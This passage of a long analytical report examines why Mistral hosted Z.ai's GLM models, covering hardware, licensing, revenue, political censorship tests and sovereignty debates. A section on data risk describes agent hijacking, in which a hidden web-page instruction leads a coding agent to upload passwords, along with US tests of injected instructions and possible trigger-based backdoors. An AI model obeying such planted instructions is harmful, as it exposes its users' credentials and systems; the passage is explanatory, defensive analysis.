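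The next table converts this into a number of accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models. The last column shows how much memory an eight-accelerator server has left after loading GLM-5.2.

| Accelerator | Memory | Needed for Medium 3.5's weights | Needed for GLM-5.2's weights | Left over with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 2 | 10 | GLM-5.2 does not fit |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1 | 6 | 375 GB |
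| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 1 | 4 | 783 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 1 | 3 | 1,551 GB |

These are minimums, because the machine also needs memory for users' contexts. On eight H200s, the remaining 375 GB would hold about eight full contexts of a million tokens, or around 80 of 100,000 tokens. In practice it would hold somewhat fewer, because the software also needs working memory. The Dell edition of GLM-5.2's download page lists three compatible servers, each with eight H200, MI300X or MI355X accelerators.

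In practice, the two models' hardware needs are closer than the table suggests. Mistral's sample command for Medium 3.5 also spreads the model over eight accelerators, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5* recommends one H200 server or two H100 servers, far more hardware than the weights alone require. A large company with a spare H200 server could run either model. A smaller company with two H100 GPUs could try Medium 3.5 but could not load GLM-5.2.

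A company that rents access to the model doesn't pay for a machine that sits idle at night. Suppose an accelerator costs $3 an hour. Running eight of them for 30 days would cost $17,280, enough to buy about 11,300 of the earlier $1.53 coding sessions at Mistral's first prices. To use that many, each member of a 50-programmer team would have to run about ten sessions every working day. A company with its own server would also need staff to maintain it, and a second server if its programmers couldn't work during an outage. Mistral pays for much less idle time because it can fill its machines with requests from many customers.

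This argument for renting applies to GLM-5.2 more than to open models in general. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, reported on 17 August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, one point below GLM-5.2. Qwen's weights would fit on a single H100 with room to spare. Less than a week after Mistral's announcement, customers with shorter jobs therefore had a serious alternative to both GLM-5.2 and a hosting contract. A composite score doesn't show that such a small model could match GLM-5.2 on jobs lasting hours.

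Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three days after Mistral's announcement. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training, so the memory figures above apply to it too.

### What the MIT licence allows

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the licensed work, as long as copies carry the copyright notice and the licence text. It offers no warranty. Z.ai advertises the licence as having "no regional limits", and NVIDIA, which also offers GLM-5.2, describes the model as ready for commercial use.

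Under the licence, Mistral can therefore host GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai's permission, set its own prices and pay Z.ai no royalty. The duty to pass on the licence notice hardly affects a hosting service, because customers receive answers and not a copy of the weights. The two companies could still have a private agreement, for instance on early access to new versions. Mistral launched GLM-5.4 on the day it was released in December, which would be consistent with such an agreement, but also with Mistral's team having already set up two similar models.

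Mistral's licence for its own flagship, Medium 3.5, is more restrictive than Z.ai's for GLM-5.2. It is a modified MIT licence that excludes companies with large revenue, and NVIDIA gives the threshold as $20 million a year. A large cloud company could host GLM-5.2 without contacting Z.ai, but it would need a deal with Mistral to host Medium 3.5. If Z.ai had included a similar clause, Mistral might have had to negotiate before selling GLM-5.2.

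## Why Mistral sold a competitor's model

The best-supported explanation for the hosting is that Mistral wanted to sell computing capacity as well as models, and GLM gave customers another reason to buy that capacity. Mistral never said so this directly. Revenue from GLM itself was probably a smaller motive. Mistral's engineers may also have learned from running the model, but there is no direct evidence that this was part of the plan.

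### What Mistral gave as its reason

In the August announcement, Mistral AI presented third-party models as a way to give customers control. It argued that companies now build AI systems from several capabilities, such as extended reasoning, high-volume production and work shaped around their own data, and should be able to choose a model for each without spreading their work over several hosts. Mistral quoted the chief executive of one customer, the American coding-agent maker Factory, who put the argument more briefly: "Different workloads need different models."

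This reason is sound but incomplete. In the same passage, Mistral wrote that it already built models for each of these needs, but if those models had met them all well, its customers would have had little use for GLM. Mistral's gap was in long coding jobs, where GLM-5.2 was far ahead of Medium 3.5. Mistral comes closer to admitting this in its documentation, where it lists GLM-5.2 as a model for "long-context coding and agentic workflows".

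In the trade press, Kitson saw a model maker turning into a supplier of infrastructure and expected customers to use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM for complex coding and agents. LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) linked the decision to demand, reporting that the success of Chinese models had influenced Mistral's strategy. Le Recul called the hosting a deliberate strategy. The business site Journal du Net reportedly attributed it to revenue and technical motives, but searches found neither the article nor any account of its contents, so none of the motives discussed here comes from it.

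On 12 May 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described its infrastructure business to a committee of the French parliament. He said that Mistral hosts models and turns electrons into tokens, according to the official record, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). That description doesn't require the models to be Mistral's own. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 a month later, so Mistral can't have invented the idea in August to excuse a late model of its own.

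### Why a busy machine is worth more than an idle one

A company that serves models has an hourly cost for each machine, whether it rents the machine or spreads the purchase price over its working life, but it charges customers by the token. Its cost per token therefore depends mainly on how many tokens each machine processes in an hour.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Mistral. Suppose a server has eight accelerators at $3 an hour each and can handle at most 40 coding sessions an hour. Each session costs the customer $1.53, as priced earlier, and uses 2.1 million tokens, most of them cached input. The host then earns about 73 cents per million tokens.

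| Illustrative server | 20% busy | 80% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Sessions per hour | 8 | 32 |
| Tokens per hour | 16.8 million | 67.2 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $1.43 | $0.36 |
| Revenue per million tokens | $0.73 | $0.73 |
| Profit or loss per hour | –$11.76 | +$24.96 |

The server breaks even at just under 16 sessions an hour, or 39% of its capacity. Beyond that, almost all the revenue from each extra session is profit. A busy server uses more electricity, but one like this draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, which would cost $1.50 an hour in total at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

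A second model improves these figures only if it brings in new work. GLM-5.2 takes up two-thirds of the memory of a server with eight H200s, so Mistral can't easily run it on the Medium 3.5 servers when they're quiet and has to give it separate ones. If the busy server's 32 sessions an hour were split evenly between two models, each on its own server and at the same prices, the total profit would fall from about $25 an hour to about $1.

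A company that trains models can also use spare machines for its own research. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026), an automated French news summary, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres and had not finished by 6 October. Mistral may therefore have been able to use the capacity it gave to GLM in August for research instead. The case for hosting other companies' models gets stronger when a large training run ends and frees its chips.

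### European Compute Units

Mistral said it aimed to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt would power around 500,000 chips, about 130 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4.

Data centres on that scale cost tens of billions of euros, most of which must be spent before customers start paying. The €3 billion that Mistral raised in September, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026), would cover only a small part of that. Lenders and investors are more willing to fund the rest if customers have already committed to buying.

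Mistral collects such commitments through European Compute Units. A company promises to buy capacity for several years, and Mistral pools this promise with those of other large buyers, which it calls an anchor group. The total helps Mistral decide how much to build, where and for whom. In return, the company gets access to the infrastructure over those years and can use it for any product on Mistral Compute, Mistral's cloud business.

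In August, Mistral did not publish a price, minimum purchase or contract length for the units, or say how much anyone had committed. It quoted supportive statements from the heads of the chipmaking equipment manufacturer ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts. None of the four mentioned GLM or any other third-party model. Amadeus's chief executive stressed capacity, control over deployment and continuity, while CMA CGM's praised Mistral's own technology, which thousands of the group's employees were starting to use.

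The link between the units and GLM is therefore an inference, but the commercial logic is strong. A buyer who signs for several years can't know which model will be best by the end. Mistral deprecated GLM-5.2 less than two months after adding it to its platform. If the capacity ran only Mistral's models, the buyer would depend on Mistral's research as well as its data centres, and in the summer of 2026 many people thought the research had fallen behind. Third-party models reduce that risk because the buyer can switch models and keep the capacity.

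A wider choice of models would matter even more if buyers have to pay for capacity they don't use, because the risk of idle machines would fall on them instead of Mistral, and they would want as many uses for the machines as possible. Contracts of this kind often work that way, but Mistral has not confirmed that its own do. The MIT licence would allow a company either to use GLM through Mistral's API or to rent machines and install the model itself, but it is unclear whether the company can spend its units on the first option or would have to take the second.

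### Demand for Chinese models

*Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (Journal du Net, 2026) analysed a year of public data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to most models on the market through one API. Monthly use rose about 18-fold, from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. Chinese models took a lasting lead over American ones around 19 March 2026 and reached almost two-thirds of use in July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so they don't explain this lead.

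Mistral's models accounted for 0.6% of the year's volume and never made the monthly top five. DeepSeek alone had 16.8%.

LeMagIT made the larger claim that Chinese models now process more than half of all tokens consumed worldwide. OpenRouter's data can't establish that because, as Journal du Net warned, the service is far from being the whole market. In Journal du Net's analysis, OpenAI didn't come first in any month, probably because its customers mostly buy from it directly. OpenRouter also undercounts Mistral, most of whose customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

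Still, OpenRouter's users are the kind of customer a hosting business needs. They pick a model for each job, pay by the token and can change supplier in minutes. Many chose Chinese models, and few chose Mistral's.

In June 2026 buyers could hardly get GLM from a European company. The Italian site ai-radar.it found 16 companies selling GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, none of them European. EUrouter later listed eight providers, which shows that the gap did not last long and that Mistral had reason to move quickly.

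Political events added to the demand for models that run in Europe. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was cut off on 12 June, the day before Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, described this as the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warned about, although it thought a long, large-scale cut-off of ordinary office software or cloud hosting was unlikely. An open-weight model is less exposed to this risk because its developer can't take back weights that a European host has already downloaded.

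Some of the demand came from large organisations. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Utiliser l’IA sans culpabiliser »* that the online bank Revolut runs GLM on dedicated servers and claims to have cut its AI bill to a tenth while delivering software faster. The French state has used Chinese models too. Mendès France (2026) reported in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* that the state's Albert API, which serves more than 70 public projects, offered a coding model from Alibaba and began a trial of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 26 July, two weeks before Mistral's announcement.

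These two cases are good evidence that European institutions would use Chinese models. They are weaker evidence that Mistral could sell those models, since Revolut chose dedicated servers and the French state has its own platform.

### How much money GLM could bring in

In May, Mensch told parliament that Mistral was targeting €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. Sacra estimated the whole company's revenue at $400 million a year, so the target was ambitious and any new income would have been welcome. Mistral has not published how much it earned from hosting.

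However, Mistral mainly installed models on the infrastructure of large companies and public bodies, and sold them tools such as Forge, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* attributed the company's financial growth to its position as a specialist in European digital sovereignty.

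A rough estimate suggests that GLM could not have brought Mistral much closer to its target in 2026. If Mistral's GLM service had immediately won traffic equal to 1% of OpenRouter's August volume, or 3.8 trillion tokens a month, it would have brought in about $2.8 million a month at the 73 cents per million tokens in the example above. From 11 August to the end of the year, that would have come to about $13 million, or a little over 1% of the target, before Mistral paid for the machines.

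Competition also limits what Mistral can earn per token. On the comparison site modelcompare.dev, *Tous les modèles de langage* lists 99 providers for GLM-5.2 and gives the same input and output prices that Mistral charged. LeMagIT's *GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash Next* (2026) reported that by late August, Z.ai and Alibaba were both working to cut inference costs further. GLM-5.3 Flash, which Mistral added in October, costs roughly a ninth as much per token as GLM-5.2 did.

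Mistral can more easily charge extra for the services it provides with the model than for the model itself. Dozens of other companies offer the same weights, but fewer of them can offer a European location, an uptime guarantee and an existing contract with the customer. On the busy server in the example, the ten percent surcharge for a guaranteed region would add $4.90 an hour and raise the profit by a fifth, if processing in that region cost no more. This is another reason to think Mistral saw GLM mainly as a way to sell its infrastructure.

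### What Mistral's engineers could learn

Mistral's engineers could study GLM without selling it, since anyone can download the weights, read Z.ai's description of the design and run tests in private. But paying customers add realistic traffic, which artificial tests reproduce poorly. Coding agents send ever longer contexts, pause while a test runs and then return with another request. A host has to decide how long to keep each context in memory, how to stop a few enormous prompts from delaying everyone else, and how to spread the experts over its processors so that none becomes a bottleneck.

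The experience of preparing and running GLM-5.2 would have been useful for Large 4. Mistral says Large 4 has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, which makes it fairly similar to GLM-5.2. Le Fil IA reported that the two models have the same context window, whereas Medium 3.5 was a dense model with a much shorter one. Mistral's engineers had been preparing or running GLM-5.2 for about eight weeks by the time the company opened the preview of Large 4.

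But Mistral already had experience with similar models. Its previous large model, Large 3, was also a mixture of experts, and Le Recul pointed out that Mistral's flagship had used a Chinese architecture since December 2025. Serving GLM-5.2 could add practice with very long contexts and with Z.ai's version of sparse attention, but little experience with training, because Mistral served the weights unchanged.

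The clearest sign that Mistral learned from hosting GLM models is that its delay behind Z.ai shrank with each version, from almost eight weeks for GLM-5.2 to none for GLM-5.4, though early access from Z.ai could also explain this. Mistral has not given technical learning as a reason for hosting the models, and learning was more likely a useful side effect than a motive.

### Does GLM take sales from Mistral's own models?

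Some customers surely chose GLM-5.2 over Medium 3.5, which was more expensive and worse at long coding jobs. Mistral could not have kept all of them by refusing to host GLM, because many other companies already sold it. A customer who went to another company for GLM could more easily have moved the rest of its business there too. If the customer stayed and used GLM through Mistral, Mistral still earned something and had a chance to sell that customer Large 4 later.

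Mistral may not have lost money when a customer switched from Medium 3.5 to GLM-5.2. It charged less per token for GLM-5.2, but each token took less than a third as much arithmetic. For the same amount of arithmetic, Mistral earned almost twice as much from GLM's output and three times as much from its input. The real advantage was smaller because GLM needs much more memory, and processors are often idle until data arrives from memory. With few customers, a GLM server could easily have been less profitable than a Medium 3.5 server.

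The greater danger is to Mistral's business in customers' own data centres. A company above the revenue limit in Medium 3.5's licence needs a commercial agreement with Mistral to run that model there, but it can run GLM without paying for a licence. By offering GLM on its platform, Mistral lets such companies test the model on their own work with almost no effort and, if they like it, move it to their own servers and stop paying Mistral. The cost and difficulty of running such a large model will deter many, but Revolut's dedicated servers show that a large company can find it worthwhile.

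Mistral kept adding GLM models even after it had a new flagship of its own, Mistral Large 4. On 2 December it presented GLM-5.4 as a model that "joins Mistral Large 4 as a top-tier option" for companies seeking sovereign AI, in a post quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる's *Mistral Cloud、Z.aiのGLM-5.4をデイゼロで提供開始* (2026). GLM-5.4 also accepts images, so it competes with Large 4 more directly than GLM-5.2 could. Large 4 is also vulnerable on price. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running it its biggest flaw at the time of the preview.

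If Mistral had hosted GLM only to fill the gap before Large 4, it could have stopped at GLM-5.3. It didn't, which suggests it expected the additional business to outweigh the lost sales of its own models. Mistral has not published usage figures for each model, so outsiders can't check whether it was right.

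## The dispute over a Chinese model on a European platform

Few people publicly objected when Mistral began hosting GLM-5.2, and the sharpest criticism came almost three months later. No government, regulator or large customer appears to have protested. But one critic tested GLM through Mistral's API, and Mistral did not respond to the results.

### Critics and defenders

Most of the trade press reported the decision without alarm. Techzine and Kitson both treated it as a change of business model and did not object to Z.ai's nationality. Two months earlier, Le Monde Informatique's *Z.ai présente GLM-5.2 taillé pour le développement longue durée* had described that nationality as an obstacle to GLM-5.2's adoption, but the article was about the model in general.

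In a long critical article on 25 August, Le Recul complained that the model came from the country against which Europe was supposed to be building its sovereignty, and that Mistral was changing what "sovereign" meant in contracts that European companies were about to sign. But it wrote that the hosting was no scandal and probably the right commercial choice.

Tristan Mendès France, who writes the French newsletter *Nouvelles du front numérique*, was harsher. On 7 November, in *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), he called every adoption of a Chinese model a small Trojan horse for Chinese propaganda. He criticised Mistral along with cloud companies, German universities and the makers of the Portuguese state's language model. He also found Europe oddly apathetic about the subject, which fits how small the controversy was.

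Mistral's best-known defender was its chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix. Le Recul, which agreed with him, quotes him as saying that GLM-5.2 is an excellent model that everyone loves, that its weights are open, and that there was no good reason to go without it.

### Where the data goes

Anyone who uses Z.ai's own service sends prompts to a Chinese company. The Italian company noze, which sells AI workstations, stresses in its guide to GLM-5.2 that running the weights elsewhere is different.

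The model's weights are numbers, so they can't open a network connection. They also don't change when Mistral's software uses them to answer a request, so the model doesn't store the customer's code.

A download can also include program code, which could in principle contact an outside server. A careful host avoids this by using its own serving software, choosing a file format that holds only numbers, and blocking outgoing connections from the machines. Mendès France accepts that the data stays in Europe and gives the hosting companies credit for it. (For Mistral this is subject to the exception for sub-processors.)

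The risk is greater when the model works as an agent. Suppose the software company in Lyon lets its GLM agent read web pages and run commands. The agent looks up an error message and opens a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to upload the project's passwords. If the model follows the instruction, it returns a function call, and the company's own program carries out the upload. Mistral's EU address can't prevent this because the data leaves from the customer's machine.

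Attacks like this, called agent hijacking, threaten models from every country. The best test of GLM-5.2's resistance is in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Testers put models to work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. They chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever worked best against each model. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

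CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

The results should carry over well to Mistral's service, because CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers rather than using Z.ai's API, and Mistral seems to do much the same.

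Z.ai could also have trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Nobody can reliably rule that out by examining the weights, but there is no public evidence that Z.ai has done it. A customer can limit the damage from either problem by giving the agent few permissions and no access to passwords, which would be sensible with an American or French model too.

### GLM's answers about China

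CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for political censorship. The most direct evidence comes from Mendès France, who sent his questions through Mistral's API. Between 23 and 31 October he collected 4,409 answers from models that European organisations offer, asking in French, English and Chinese about subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. GLM repeated propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English.

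These percentages apply only to questions chosen because they were sensitive, so they don't predict how often GLM would mislead an ordinary customer. They also combine refusals with propaganda, and a refusal does less harm because the user can see it. The name "GLM" covered three models on Mistral's platform by the end of that week.

Other Chinese models did no better on average, though they varied a lot. The table combines the results of this test with those of Mendès France's test of the two Chinese models on the French state's Albert platform. The two tests used different sets of questions, so small differences mean little.

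| Model | Offered by | Language | Propaganda or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | Mistral | Chinese | 64% |
| GLM | Mistral | English | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 | OVHcloud | English | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 | OVHcloud | French | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | French state | French | 86% |
| Qwen3-Coder | French state | French | 28% |

For the Albert test, Mendès France asked each model 20 questions, 20 times each. DeepSeek made false claims or repeated Beijing's line in 166 of its 400 answers and refused in most of the others. Qwen3-Coder refused only 13 times, so nearly all its bad answers made false claims or repeated Beijing's line. It answered no all 20 times when asked whether there were internment camps in Xinjiang.

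The language of the question affects models differently. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The result for GLM suggests that it isn't safe in English, so a European customer can't assume that a Chinese model will be safe in that language.

Mistral's own models have similar problems in Chinese. Medium denied that the Xinjiang camps exist in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, and in none of 10 in French and English. American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. In Chinese, Large 4 refused to write a tribute to the victims of 4 June 1989, sometimes citing Chinese law. The OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026) reports that the media-rating company NewsGuard found that Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, repeated false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state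 campaigns more than half the time.

Such behaviour can spread through training data. Mendès France points to Amália, the Portuguese state's model, whose developers used DeepSeek to generate some of its safety data and an Alibaba tool to filter it. Amália answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989, while EuroLLM, the European model its developers built it from, never did.

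Because Mistral serves GLM unmodified, customers get whatever political training Z.ai put into it. GLM-5.2's licence allowed Mistral to change this by retraining the model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove Chinese censorship. But a retrained GLM might perform differently from the model developers had already tested.

A cheaper remedy is to add safeguards around the model. The Swiss company Infomaniak uses Qwen in its assistant, and told Mendès France that it adds instructions, filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia. The assistant correctly answered the few questions he tried.

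The French state's page for DeepSeek carries a notice that the model may censor some answers. Mistral AI's short entry for GLM-5.2 has no such notice. This omission is the strongest criticism of Mistral's conduct, because the company could have added a notice in an afternoon.

### Political bias in code, and help for hackers

Mistral sold GLM mainly for programming, where questions about Tiananmen are rare, but political training can still affect code. Mendès France tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 17 programming tasks that touched on sensitive subjects, running each task 15 times. The model refused or repeated the Chinese government's position in 58% of its answers. When he asked for a web component to display a list of Xinjiang camps, it never wrote one and instead described the camps as legitimate vocational training centres.

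A subtler problem would be code that works but is less secure, which a programmer might not notice. According to Mendès France, the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that 27% of the code DeepSeek wrote was dangerous when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it did not. The difference needn't be deliberate, because training a model to treat a word as bad could plausibly make its work worse in general. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of GLM, so a newspaper or human rights group wanting to build software with it should run its own.

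Security researchers worried more that GLM-5.2 would help criminals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported concern that it would make advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. CAISI's results partly support this. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required building a working attack on a web browser's software. However, it was less capable at this work than Claude Opus 4.8, scoring 21.4 against 38.1.

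Mistral's hosting adds little to this danger. A criminal can download the weights and remove the refusals, whereas a Mistral customer has an account and is subject to automated monitoring. However, hosting the model doesn't give Mistral all of Z.ai's protections. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a host has to supply its own screening and monitoring.

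### If Z.ai stops publishing weights

If Z.ai stopped releasing weights tomorrow, Mistral could go on serving the GLM versions it had, and its customers could download their own copies.

They would lose access to future versions. The model they kept would lack information about new programming tools, and competing models would soon outperform it. Another company could train it further, but this would be much harder than continuing Z.ai's own work because Z.ai has not released its training data.

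Several signs in 2026 suggested that the supply might not last. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) mentions that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai opened the GLM-5.3 API first and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk. The model's licence was also stricter. According to noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, it follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for model-hosting businesses with annual revenue above $10 billion. That doesn't affect Mistral, whose revenue target for 2026 was €1 billion, but Z.ai could set a lower limit next time, and Mistral already sets a much lower one for its own Medium 3.5.

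Dependence on a closed American model carries a more sudden risk. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June because the US Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from supplying them to any foreign national. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models worldwide, so its customers lost them at once. A Chinese ban on publishing weights would leave Mistral's customers with a working model that slowly became outdated.

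GLM-5.2 customers felt their dependence on Mistral before any dependence on Z.ai. Mistral scheduled the model's retirement for 31 October, although Z.ai had done nothing to prevent further use. Customers who wanted to keep using GLM-5.2 had to switch to another host or run it on their own servers.

### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.

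Under the listing, anyone who wants to send Z.ai chips, software or technical information covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. This applies to European companies too, so Mistral could not resell Nvidia chips to Z.ai without a licence. But the listing doesn't forbid anyone to buy from Z.ai or use its products.

Mistral supplies nothing to Z.ai when it downloads GLM, and US export rules generally exclude published software and technology. The listing therefore almost certainly doesn't prevent a European company from running published weights. American practice is consistent with this reading. CAISI, which is part of the department that maintains the list, downloaded GLM-5.2 from the American platform Hugging Face, and Microsoft and NVIDIA both offer the model.

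Closer cooperation would be riskier. If Mistral's engineers sent Z.ai unpublished American technical information, such as how to get better performance from Nvidia's newest chips, they might need an export licence. Receiving a new GLM model early would not require one, because that is not an export to Z.ai.

Companies can face political pressure even over conduct the law allows. In April, two US House committees questioned Airbnb about its use of Qwen and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about a model built on Kimi. In July, House committees opened an inquiry into the delivery company DoorDash. Mistral also sells inference in the United States and could face similar questions.

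### Did Washington tell its partners to choose sides?

Le Recul wrote that, four days after Mistral's announcement, Washington announced that it would ask its partners to choose a side. The plan was real, but "announced" is too strong. Reuters had seen a draft State Department letter and spoken to a US official. Its story, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), describes the United States as "preparing" to deliver the message.

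The draft was for the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Countries that also joined China's AI framework would lose their place in Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Kazakhstan had already joined both. The Chinese side replied through the state newspaper Global Times, where *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cited observers who expected the pressure to fail.

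The threat in the State Department letter, as reported, concerned which coalitions governments joined. Mistral, a French company, did not make France a member of any coalition by running Chinese weights on its own machines. The timing was awkward for Mistral, but the letter would not have required it to drop GLM. It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter.

### What "sovereign" means

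The argument about credibility depends on what Mistral's customers think they are getting. Mistral defines sovereignty as control by the customer, who should also keep the value created with AI. GLM fits this definition fairly well because customers can choose it, run it in Europe and take it elsewhere.

But the same announcement contains another definition of sovereignty. Olivier Sichel, the head of the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts, wrote, "Innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe." He was praising Mistral's computing business and did not mention GLM. By his standard, a company that needs Z.ai's next model isn't sovereign, wherever the servers are.

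Mendès France thinks hosting a model in Paris changes little if its training has given it the Chinese Communist Party's line. He notes that Cloud Temple offers Chinese models and holds SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's label for trusted cloud services. The label covers the security of the hosting, not a model's opinions.

Mistral, a French company, had recently benefited from complaints about a Chinese model. In early June, the French Treasury gave about a hundred officials an assistant built on Qwen. Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026) reported that the Treasury stopped the trial on 23 June after users complained of slanted answers about China, and switched to a Mistral model the next day. Seven weeks later, Mistral announced that it would offer a Chinese model.

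The European hosts OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom also sell Chinese models, and the Italian company Regolo advertises a "DeepSeek European sovereign API". But these companies mainly promise a European place to run software, whereas Mistral had also promised that Europe could build its own models. Hosting GLM hardly affects the promise of European hosting, but it weakens the promise of European models, at least for long coding jobs, where Mistral had nothing as good to sell in August.

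Some customers cared more about the price. The Berlin search engine Ecosia decided to drop Mistral after five months and use Qwen, GLM and Kimi through another supplier, according to *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장* (송, 2026). Ecosia's chief executive said this would halve the cost. Mistral was already selling GLM by then, but that wasn't enough to keep Ecosia as a customer.

### Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek's design

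Mistral had used Chinese work before. Researchers compared configuration files and found that Mistral Large 3, the company's December 2025 flagship, has the architecture of DeepSeek V3. According to Le Recul, both models have 61 layers, represent each token inside the network with 7,168 numbers and use DeepSeek's method of compressing the memory needed for attention. The one difference the researchers noted is that Mistral used half as many experts, each twice as large, which leaves the total size about the same.

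A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. Before training, the weights are random, and the network contains no information about Tiananmen or anything else. Its knowledge and habits come from the data and methods the developer uses to train it. Large 3 has its own tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Le Recul takes this as a sign that Mistral trained the model from scratch, which is a reasonable inference because a model's weights are closely tied to its tokeniser.

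Mistral therefore trained Large 3 itself using DeepSeek's design, whereas it runs GLM as Z.ai trained it, including any political bias. Borrowing a published design is normal in AI research, including within China, where Z.ai took GLM-5.2's sparse attention from DeepSeek. Mistral's use of DeepSeek's design does undercut any suggestion that its technology was purely European before August 2026. But if DeepSeek closed down, Mistral could keep using the design and would still know how to train its next model.

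Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, falls between the two and can pass on some of the other model's behavior. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) records a former employee's allegation that Mistral secretly distilled a model from DeepSeek and presented it as its own. The allegation dates from August 2025, before Large 3 came out, and remains unproven. Medium's denials about Xinjiang are not good evidence for the allegation, because a model could also learn them from ordinary Chinese web pages.

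## From GLM hosting to Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 eight weeks after it announced the hosting of GLM, but the dates don't support treating the new model as a result of the hosting. Mistral was almost certainly preparing a large model before 11 August, and any money or experience it gained from GLM by October was small compared with what Large 4 needed.

### From late August to the end of October

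Nothing in Mistral AI's news feed in late August pointed to a new flagship model. The company posted about a search tool on 20 August and about HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, on 24 August. In September it announced that it had raised €3 billion. It added GLM-5.3 to its platform on 28 September and opened the preview of Large 4 eight days later.

The model's nickname, "Le Chonk" ("chonk" is internet slang for a very fat cat), goes back to the cat meme of June. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that fans had invented a Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", with 30 trillion parameters and a speed of "1,000 meows per second". Arthur Mensch joined in and gave its proper name as "le gros chaton" (the big kitten). Mistral executives told Franzen that the name "Le Chonk" was a nod to people who had been rooting for the company to build a massive model (*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk',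 a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). The meme shows that some of Mistral's followers wanted a very large model well before GLM arrived, though it is poor evidence of what Mistral was training in June.

Mistral held back the weights for about three weeks after the preview. During that time, cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities tested the model with reduced moderation, and Mistral kept training it.

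### Conflicting figures

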